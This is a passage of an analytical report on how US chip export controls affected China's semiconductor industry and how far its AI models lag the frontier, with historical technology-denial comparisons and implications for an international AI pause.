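China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2019, so American controls did not start the effort. In 2014 the government created a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion). In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a goal of 40 per cent self-sufficiency in core components by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025.

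But the effort was going badly by its own standards. In 2020 companies headquartered in China supplied only about 6 per cent of the chips the country used, by value, according to the research firm IC Insights. Although the government could pay for factories, it could not easily persuade successful companies to buy from them. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and had no commercial reason to move its best chips to SMIC. SMIC in turn preferred American, Japanese and Dutch tools, since one unreliable machine can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps.

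Spending rose after 2019. The government set up a second national fund of 204 billion yuan in October 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The second fund is weak evidence of a response to the Huawei listing, because officials had been planning it since 2018. The third came after the controls of 2022 and 2023 and is easier to connect with them.

The larger change was that Chinese companies turned to domestic suppliers. Huawei moved its orders to SMIC because it had no alternative, and Chinese factories began trying domestic tools in case they lost access to foreign ones. Annual reports from NAURA, the country's largest toolmaker, and figures from the industry association SEMI show how much this helped NAURA.

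| | 2016 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAURA's revenue, billion yuan | 1.6 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
| Spending on chipmaking equipment in China, $ billion | 6.5 | 13.5 | 49.6 |

Before 2019, NAURA was already growing faster than its market by about 6 per cent a year, and after 2019 the difference rose to about 15 per cent. If NAURA had only kept pace with the market after 2019, its 2024 revenue would have been about half as large. This rough comparison covers only one company, which also sells equipment for making other products such as solar panels, but it suggests that the controls sped up a shift that had already begun.

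Most of the $49.6 billion spent on chipmaking equipment in China in 2024 went to foreign toolmakers, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China that year. Part of the apparent growth of China's chip industry is therefore spending on foreign equipment.

Among 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's technology exchange between 2022 and 2026, the share working on chokepoints rose from under 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis reported in 24tv.ua's *Санкції США мали неочікувано корисний ефект для Китаю, показують дані Morgan Stanley*. The rise may reflect government priorities as much as investors' judgement, because Chinese regulators decide which companies may list.

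Beijing now relies less on persuading chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring them to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines where no domestic machine was good enough. Beijing could have imposed such a rule without American controls, but the rule would have been much harder to justify to factories that could freely buy better machines.

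### Did the controls speed China up or hold it back?

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst who advises companies on China, argued in *American Affairs* in 2024 that the controls got Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers to work together, which years of industrial policy had failed to do. He wrote that the two groups had largely ignored each other before the controls, and that Huawei then became the centre of a national effort. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) also concludes that American restrictions since 2019 sped up a longstanding programme, and that renewed H200 sales would not slow it.

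Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, argues the opposite. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only about 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and Nvidia could make many more of them. He also pointed out that the 950PR had a lower peak speed than the earlier 910C, probably because Huawei had been using up its TSMC dies and now had to design for SMIC.

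SMIC's plans support McGuire. It ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but ASML could never deliver it. In December 2020 SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC engineer, wrote that the company had finished developing its 7 nm process. He said it had also started on the key technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm but was waiting for the EUV machine. Liang was threatening to resign and had reason to present his work well. Still, with that machine SMIC would probably have reached 5 nm years ago, and it could have made more 7 nm chips with fewer exposures.

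These two accounts are compatible, because Triolo mainly describes how much of the supply chain China owns, and McGuire describes how much computing power it can produce. Without the controls, Huawei would probably be selling better AI chips made by TSMC, while SMIC would have better machines and fewer Chinese customers for its most advanced processes. NAURA and the other toolmakers would be smaller. China would have more computing power but would depend more on foreign suppliers for it.

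The disagreement over how long the loss will last is harder to resolve. If the EUV prototype is making chips in quantity by 2030, China will have replaced its most important missing machine about eleven years after the Dutch government held back SMIC's order. If the optics take as long as they took Zeiss and ASML, SMIC will spend most of the 2030s printing each layer several times on immersion scanners. Neither outcome alone would determine how long the loss lasts, because a factory needs dozens of EUV machines and ASML will have moved on to better ones.

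## How close have Chinese AI developers stayed to the frontier?

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were about six months behind the best American ones. China's own chips were much further behind. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. Chinese models can be closer to the frontier than Chinese chips because developers can train on foreign chips, and a finished model is a file they can carry across borders. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips there, and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

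It is therefore hard to tell from a country's chip output how good its models are, or from a model's test scores whether the country could have trained it alone. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much. Much of the difference between those ratios comes from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

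### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 every model to lead this index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

A second analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. From January to May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind the frontier. Chinese companies made the highest-scoring open models in that period, and American companies made the highest-scoring closed ones. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which that day's best open model would have matched the frontier.

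Epoch generously counted an open model as level with an earlier closed model unless the closed model scored higher in more than 95 per cent of re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error overlap, so K2.6 might count as level under the first rule, but not under the second.

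Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn four months into seven or eight. But according to the post, people often test Chinese models through outside providers, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger.

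*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking ability. It puts two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

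V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than an American model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its lag on that test was longer than the headline range. AISI also warns that the results cover only hacking and do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

The shortest estimates of the gap came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, ranked K3 behind only the two newest American models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. One American analyst wrote that China had caught up. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment then found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

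A short lag can also go with a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, level with an American model from 3.4 months earlier. But the leading model at the time scored 60, and China might need much longer than 3.4 months to get from 51 to 60.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Heffernan cites a gap of 2.7 per cent in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. On Arena's scale, that 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Percentage gaps like these mean little, because adding 1,000 points to both scores would make the gap much smaller without changing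 how often people prefer each model.

The newest estimate of the lag is about six and a half months. It comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

IFP also estimated Chinese companies' computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips. IFP made this forecast shortly before Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026.

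Chinese companies acquired some of these chips legally. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). In 2026 Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia makes these cards mainly for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

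IFP estimates that smuggled chips provide about another fifth of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates their number with simulations based on indictments and press investigations. In one case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) instead used Chinese government records and trade data, and identified university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes.

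Enforcement has had some effect on smuggling. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, 80,000 Hours reports. But Chinese developers then relied more on renting, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter article *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's computing power to chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these chips provide about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those developers could only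 have rented or smuggled the chips.

Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier, depended heavily on rented chips. According to Parekh, The Information reported that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these data centres were vital to training K3.

### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also use distillation, in which they collect the answers of stronger American models and train their own models to imitate them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from research into industry. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. It is not illegal, but American companies object that Chinese developers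 use their models' outputs without permission and on a huge scale.

IFP estimates that China's shortage of computing power alone would put it about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes about half that gap. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This comparison holds if each doubling of the American computing advantage adds equally to the lag. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each adds about 3.25 months. Distillation removes about 6.5 months, or two doublings, which is equivalent to cutting the advantage from 16-fold to fourfold.

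IFP's estimate may give distillation too much credit. If IFP attributed everything that computing power couldn't explain to distillation, the estimate would also include the effects of Chinese researchers' skill, published American research and any tuning for public tests. Even Anthropic, which competes with these companies and accuses them of copying its models, lists talent among the reasons they have stayed close. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

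### Which models were trained on Huawei chips?

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one on them. A company can answer each request on a small group of chips, so a fault affects only a few users. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so one fault can stop them all.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project, lists support for the model on several Huawei systems. This is fairly good evidence, because anyone with the hardware can download the model and software and try it. But it does not show which chips DeepSeek used for training.

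The best-documented case of a large model trained on Ascend chips is Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This shows that such training is possible, although the account is Huawei's own and the model was not among China's leaders. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

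Paul Triolo told VOA that by late 2026 Zhipu and DeepSeek were working with Huawei to build systems around its chips, and that some Chinese developers trained on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Hindustan Times reported that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary. None of this shows that a leading Chinese model has been trained entirely on Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the performance of models trained that way would be "the real benchmark going forward".

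China is therefore capable in AI but does not have an independent AI industry. Its developers do a lot of original work, but they do it mostly on American chips and partly with the help of American models.

### Will the gap widen?

In November 2026, many observers expected the gap to grow because Washington and the American developers were restricting several of these routes at once. Tao says CNBC reported that the gap could widen through 2027. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers had estimated internally in October that losing distillation completely could increase the lag from three to six months to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end.

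Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, but VOA reports that the gap could grow to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Tencent's president said its model training would slow. According to Hindustan Times, smaller developers are more exposed because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors.

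By IFP's figures, losing distillation would probably matter more than losing rented chips. Rented chips make up a little over a fifth of China's supply, and without them the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 20. If each doubling of that advantage adds 3.25 months to the lag, losing rented chips would add only about one month, while losing distillation would add six and a half. This rough calculation understates the importance of renting, because the rented clusters are best suited to large training runs. Chan expects the limits on renting to hurt the next generation of models, and the limits on distillation to hurt sooner, because they affect the later training that improves existing models.

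The contrary view is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Chan said that Chinese developers focus on efficiency for reasons that include limited computing power, limited capital and Beijing's priorities. AISI compared V4-Pro with an American model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices, and the American model cost $12.50. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, because a company can sell at a loss.

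Scarcity may also encourage developers to release their models openly. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied open-source AI projects to modify them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the controls of 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The researchers claim only an association, and both governments had promoted open-source AI before the controls.

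Open models also make the controls less effective at limiting how widely China uses AI. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that these models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so Chinese factories can adopt it and gather industrial data without the best chips. Wider use doesn't put China's developers at the frontier, though. More efficient methods don't either if the developers publish them, because American companies can use the same methods with 16 times as much computing power.

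### What to look for in 2027

The first Chinese models of 2027 will be weak evidence for either view, because their developers may have done most of the training before the restrictions took effect. The licence deadline for data centres already renting to Chinese companies is 17 February 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and middlemen might find chips to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. How far Chinese models lag the frontier will therefore be informative only alongside evidence about whether the restrictions really cut off access.

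| Lag in late 2027 | If the foreign routes have mostly closed | If they are still open |
|---|---|---|
| About six months or less | Favours the view that scarcity drives efficiency | Little evidence, since foreign inputs could still explain it |
| Nine months or more | Favours the forecast of a widening gap | Suggests another cause, such as faster American progress |

The strongest evidence for the efficiency view would be a leading model trained wholly on Chinese chips that scored within about six months of the frontier on private tests. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain the long training runs such a model needs. Chan expects that in the near term the gap will widen and foreign governments will find the Chinese industry harder to cut off. A model trained wholly on Chinese chips but a year behind the frontier would fit that view.

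## How many years does it take, and what decides it?

The denied states described so far took three to 22 years to make a first working product. The years in the table run from the refusal, or the rule behind it, to the first test, delivery or sale that showed the product worked. The distance from the frontier is the lag at that date.

| State and technology | Refusal | First working product | Years | Distance from the frontier | Outside help |
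|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | 7 years | Wartime work at Los Alamos |
| France, atomic bomb | 1946 | 1960 | 13 | 15 years | Wartime work in Montreal |
| China, atomic bomb | 1959 | 1964 | 5 | 19 years | Soviet equipment and training until 1960 |
| Pakistan, atomic bomb | 1974 | About 1990 | 16 | 45 years | Stolen centrifuge design, Chinese bomb design |
| India, power reactor (Madras-1) | 1974 | 1984 | 10 | 17 years | Canadian design |
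| India, cryogenic rocket engine | 1993 | 2014 | 20 | 50 years | Russian engines, possibly drawings |
| Soviet Union, Ryad computers | 1950 | 1972 | 22 | 7–8 years | IBM documents, diverted machinery |
| France, Iris 80 computer | 1965 | 1971 | 6 | 7 years | American licence for earlier models |
| India, PARAM supercomputer | 1987 | 1991 | 4 | Up to 9 years | British processors |
| China, 7 nm phone processor | 2020 | 2023 | 3 | 5 years | Dutch scanners, other foreign tools |
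| China, EUV lithography machine | 2019 | None by late 2026 | 7 so far | – | Former ASML engineers, ASML parts |

Five of the ten finished products in the table took six years or less. But the table makes denial look easier to overcome than it is, because it leaves out countries that never finished. Libya, for example, gave up on nuclear weapons after 33 years.

The counts change a great deal with the starting date. France took 13 years to build a bomb if the count starts with the McMahon Act, but only five from its decision to build one. The Soviet figure falls from 22 years to five if the count starts in 1967, when the government announced the Ryad family. SMIC's three years become nine if the count starts with China's national chip fund of 2014, and India's 20 years on the rocket engine become 28 if it starts with the country's first programme in 1986. Counting from the refusal is more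 useful for judging how long a new ban might hold, while counting from the decision is more useful for judging how hard the product is to build.

The number of years also depends on the end date chosen, because a first product can be scarce and unreliable. The CIA's 1985 study put the Ryad computers seven to eight years behind IBM's by date of first delivery, and about four years further behind after allowing for quantity, quality and performance for the price. None of the computer and chip makers in the table has reached the stricter end point of an independent industry.

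### Fixed and moving targets

The cases differ most clearly in whether an old design is still useful. A bomb built to the American design of 1945 would still destroy a city, so Pakistan got most of what it wanted from a weapon that came 45 years after the first. A computer that far behind would be almost useless, so a state that wants a computer or chip industry has to keep improving its products as the leaders improve theirs.

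The Soviet Union pursued both kinds of target. It tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. In 1983, American intelligence estimated that Soviet military technology was about five years behind the West overall, but that the Soviet Union led the world in chemical warfare and was as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (Gannes, 1985), an article in Fortune magazine, similarly reported that the country had closed much of its technology gap since 1945 but was in danger of falling further behind in microelectronics.

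A country that buys a technology can still remain behind because the technology keeps changing. In the mid-1970s, for example, the Soviet Union bought a complete, modern Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires with a thin magnetic coating. The CIA reported that the Japanese handed the factory over in December 1976, the same year their own firm stopped making plated-wire memory.

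Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much the movement matters. Suppose a follower is ten years behind and covers two years of frontier progress every year. The leader moves on by one year in that time, so the gap shrinks by one year annually and the follower catches up in ten. In general,

years to catch up = lag ÷ (follower's pace − 1)

If the target is fixed, the follower only has to make up the original ten years of progress, so the catch-up time is the lag divided by the follower's pace.

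| Follower's pace (years of frontier progress per year) | Years to reach a fixed target | Years to catch a moving one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | Never |

Suppose a follower starts ten years behind, and denial slows it from two years of frontier development per year to 1.25. That delays a bomb by three years and parity in chips by thirty. After 20 years at the slower pace, the follower has covered 25 years of frontier development but is still five years behind. The denial will look like a failure to someone who considers only the follower's products and a success to someone who considers only the gap.

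Real paces are hard to measure, but the Soviet pace in mainframe computers was about 1, since the CIA found the same lag in both Ryad generations. In the late 1970s, Western experts quoted by Time magazine put Soviet computing three to ten years behind, depending on the technology, and saw no sign of the gap closing. The CIA gave almost the same range in 1985. In microelectronics, the Pentagon's figures show the American lead shrinking by six years in ten, which implies a Soviet pace of about 1.6. At that pace the Soviet Union would have caught up by the mid-1990s, but the CIA's semiconductor estimates make it doubtful that the pace was so fast.

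China has also not narrowed the gap in making advanced processors recently (a pace of 1 or less). SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in 2023 and still at least five years behind in late 2025. Huawei's phones lagged less than SMIC's factories. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Kwang and Lee, 2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei's best processor of late 2025 performed like that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

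SMIC's method of printing each layer several times may also slow its progress as chips become more detailed. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack says that three exposures on an immersion scanner cost about the same as one on an EUV machine. With four or more, EUV is cheaper. Huawei hopes to get around this by placing circuits closer together and shortening the connections between them. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), it aims by 2031 to pack transistors as densely as a 1.4 nm process would. TSMC plans to start producing at that level in 2028, so meeting the target would cut the lag in density to about three years. But this is a company's target for five years ahead, and a chip's performance depends on more than density.

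### When might China have its own EUV machine?

Forecasts for the unfinished row of the table depend mostly on the pace they assume. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history as a guide. One of its methods finds the old ASML machine that China's best current machine resembles, then adds the years ASML took to get from there to a commercial product. This assumes a pace of 1, meaning that China would take as long as ASML did.

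An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's progress to ASML's in 2004. Commercial chips from ASML's EUV machines arrived 15 years later, in 2019, so the same interval from 2026 would end in 2041. The bank UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

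The Chinese government's target of 2028 would require a much faster pace, but some parts are still at an early stage. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt Chinese source. Early versions of ASML's production machines had 125 to 150 watts, still far too little to make chips in volume. The real gap is probably wider, because the Chinese company seems to measure its output before losses that ASML's figures account for. These dates imply that the denial of EUV will have held for nine to 22 years from 2019.

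### China and the Soviet Union compared

Several other conditions might explain why some denied states do better than others. The first is whether the state was already working on the technology. Nearly every state in the table was, including China and the Soviet Union, so an early start cannot explain much of the difference in their results. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey 2019) traces China's state support for chips to the 1950s. China made an integrated circuit in 1965, before Taiwan or South Korea had a chip industry, but later fell behind both (South China Morning Post, *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance*).

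Every case in the table also had state money, which may be necessary but clearly wasn't enough. China's three national chip funds add up to 687 billion yuan. The Soviet state paid for its whole computer industry, yet in 1987 the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* reported that Gorbachev was still urging his scientists and factories to narrow the gap in microelectronics and computers.

The two countries differ more in the size of their markets. China bought $192.5 billion of chips in 2021, nearly 35 per cent of world sales, according to the Hoover Institution. Foreign companies supplied nearly all of them, which left domestic firms a lot of business to win. Soviet production was tiny. The CIA estimated that firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. It suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000.

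Volume affects quality because a factory that makes millions of chips soon finds out which steps ruin them. American manufacturers gave the same explanation for their own high yields. But volume cannot explain the whole Soviet lag. The Soviet Union built five to ten El'brus supercomputers a year, about as many as the American firm Cray delivered, but none was comparable to a Cray.

Both countries had many skilled engineers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the Soviet supply world-class. A second paper by VerWey, from August 2019, was less positive about China, predicting that its chip plans would fall short because it had too few skilled people and faced intense competition. China has since recruited some skilled people from abroad. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Huawei's research centre for chipmaking equipment has 30,000 employees, including many from ASML and the leading American toolmakers.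 The Soviet Union could not hire many of IBM's engineers, though it could steal the company's documents.

Leaks in the controls helped both countries. A CIA official said in 1982 that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. China, by contrast, could legally buy much of what it needed. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese state-owned firms' share of worldwide revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 at each toolmaker it studied. Suppliers also have more to lose by refusing China than they had by refusing the Soviet Union. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

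The last condition is whether firms can learn to run, repair and improve the technology they obtain. The Soviet plated-wire factory could in principle produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of its capacity, because Soviet metals were not good enough. Software shows the problem even more clearly. The CIA thought a Soviet team would need one to four years to copy an American microprocessor, while a novice could copy a program immediately. Yet Soviet programmers were five to ten years behind in building large software systems, because copying programs did not teach them how to write new ones.

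Chinese firms have absorbed foreign technology much better than Soviet firms did. They now make about 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells and of its lithium-ion batteries. Chinese machines made up about 35 per cent of the tools installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Levin and colleagues were more sceptical in 2023. They argued that China shared some Soviet weaknesses, such as poor links between universities and business, and pointed out that firms wholly or partly owned by the state did 67.6 per cent of corporate R&D in 2019. According to TrendForce, Chinese industry leaders call their own chip sector "small, fragmented and weak", with more than 180 companies making factory equipment. The growth in domestic tools since 2023 supports the more optimistic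 view of Chinese firms, except in lithography.

### What the cases cannot separate

China has a bigger market than the Soviet Union had, easier access to foreign machines, more competition between firms and a better record of absorbing technology. Because the two countries differ in all these ways at once, it is impossible to tell from comparing them which difference matters most.

Comparing different tools within China avoids part of this problem, because the market, the government and the pool of engineers are much the same. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts China's share of the 2025 world market at 12.6 per cent for polishing tools, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning tools, and 0.2 per cent for lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output of immersion scanners at about five a year, against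 ASML's 130. Chinese factories had used ASML's immersion scanners for years, so having working examples to study was not enough. But they also had little reason to try a Chinese scanner while they could buy ASML's, so either the difficulty of the technology or the lack of customers could explain the slow progress.

The distinction between fixed and moving targets has a similar weakness. Bombs are fixed targets, but they also have a single customer that will pay almost any price, so the two effects are hard to separate. The Soviet case helps a little, because the state bought the computers too and they still lagged. This suggests that a moving target is harder to reach even with a guaranteed buyer, although central planning may also explain the lag.

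The harm a denial does is also difficult to separate from the effort it provokes, because the lag measures only their combined effect. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes price spikes and job losses in China's chip industry after the first controls, along with an all-out state campaign for self-sufficiency.

Outside help is the hardest condition to judge because every state in the table had some. The table therefore shows how long states took to overcome incomplete denials, and a complete denial could last much longer.

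## Does denial undermine a pause that relies on a few capable states?

Critics who say that denial undermines an AI pause are making an argument with four steps:

1. A pause is feasible because only a few states can build frontier AI.
2. Governments can keep the number small by denying chips and chipmaking tools to everyone else.
3. Denied states respond by building their own chip industries, and so become capable.
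4. Denial therefore increases the number of capable states and defeats itself.

There is little historical evidence that denial creates capable states. Critics have a better argument about China, which would have been capable with or without American controls. The controls gave China a reason to stop relying on American chips, and the United States cannot hold a country to a pause by threatening to cut off chips that the country makes itself.

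### Why the number of states matters

Suppose, as an illustration, that each state has a 0.9 probability of keeping to a pause, regardless of what the others do. The probability that all of them keep to it is then 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) for two states, 0.73 for three and 0.59 for five.

The length of the pause matters too. If each state has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the pause in any one year, two states have only a 35 per cent chance of both lasting five years. Five states have the same chance of all lasting two years.

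Real governments would watch one another, though, and would probably stay or leave together. If they always made the same choice, the pause would have a 0.9 probability of surviving no matter how many states it covered. It also matters who leaves, because the others would have time to respond to a breach by a country several years behind the frontier, but not to one by the United States.

At the moment, the capable states are essentially the United States and China. According to an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models.

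A pause would be easier to negotiate and inspect with only two such states, but that wouldn't make either of them want one. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence". It would cover methods of testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but neither would slow development.

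Denial also needs the cooperation of governments without frontier developers, such as those of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But one refusal may be enough to stop a country from making its own advanced AI chips, because it needs several inputs at once. CoCom was easier to get around because several members often made the same machine, and any of them could sell it.

### What a chip ban can enforce

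American rules already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Of these, only China mass-produces its own AI chips, and its effort began long before the controls. Most of the others have needed licences only since 2023, so this is a short test, but so far the requirement has not led any of them to mass-produce AI chips.

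Denying a country new chips is much less useful if it already has a lot of them, because it can keep using those. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit in about a month. The Institute for Progress put Chinese companies' computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, so such a run would need only about 0.02 per cent of it.

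Cutting off supply could therefore stop China from keeping up as the frontier advances, but it could not hold China to a limit that low. Enforcing such a limit would take inspectors with access to Chinese data centres, or a Chinese government that enforced it itself. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further. Cutting off supply would matter more in a long pause, because chips wear out and need replacing.

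### More capable states, or a less dependent one?

Denial may lead a country to become capable when it otherwise would not have. Or it may only make a country that would have become capable anyway less dependent on its suppliers. Critics of denial often fail to distinguish these effects, which have different consequences for a pause.

France would have built a nuclear arsenal either way, but the American refusal to sell it uranium for weapons led it to enrich its own. The refusal didn't change the number of nuclear states, but it left the United States with less influence over one of them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes largely because they still depended on the United States.

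In China, too, denial has mainly affected how much the country depends on foreign technology. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that American controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency but make the goal much harder to reach. A Tech Policy Press article critical of the controls reports that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design products around Chinese ones.

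China's independence would matter least under a treaty that China had helped write and wanted to keep, since Beijing would have to consent and admit inspectors anyway. It would matter more during the negotiations. Salib's proposal to bring Beijing into a deal by threatening to throttle its AI industry works only while China needs something the United States can withhold. Independence would also matter if China broke the treaty, because the other members could not stop its factories by refusing to supply them.

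China could also increase the number of capable states by selling chips to countries that the other suppliers refuse. Goswami says China is already trying to form a rival club of suppliers in semiconductors and AI. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it has few to export. If it becomes able to export more, a pause would require China to deny chips to other countries as well as limit its own training.

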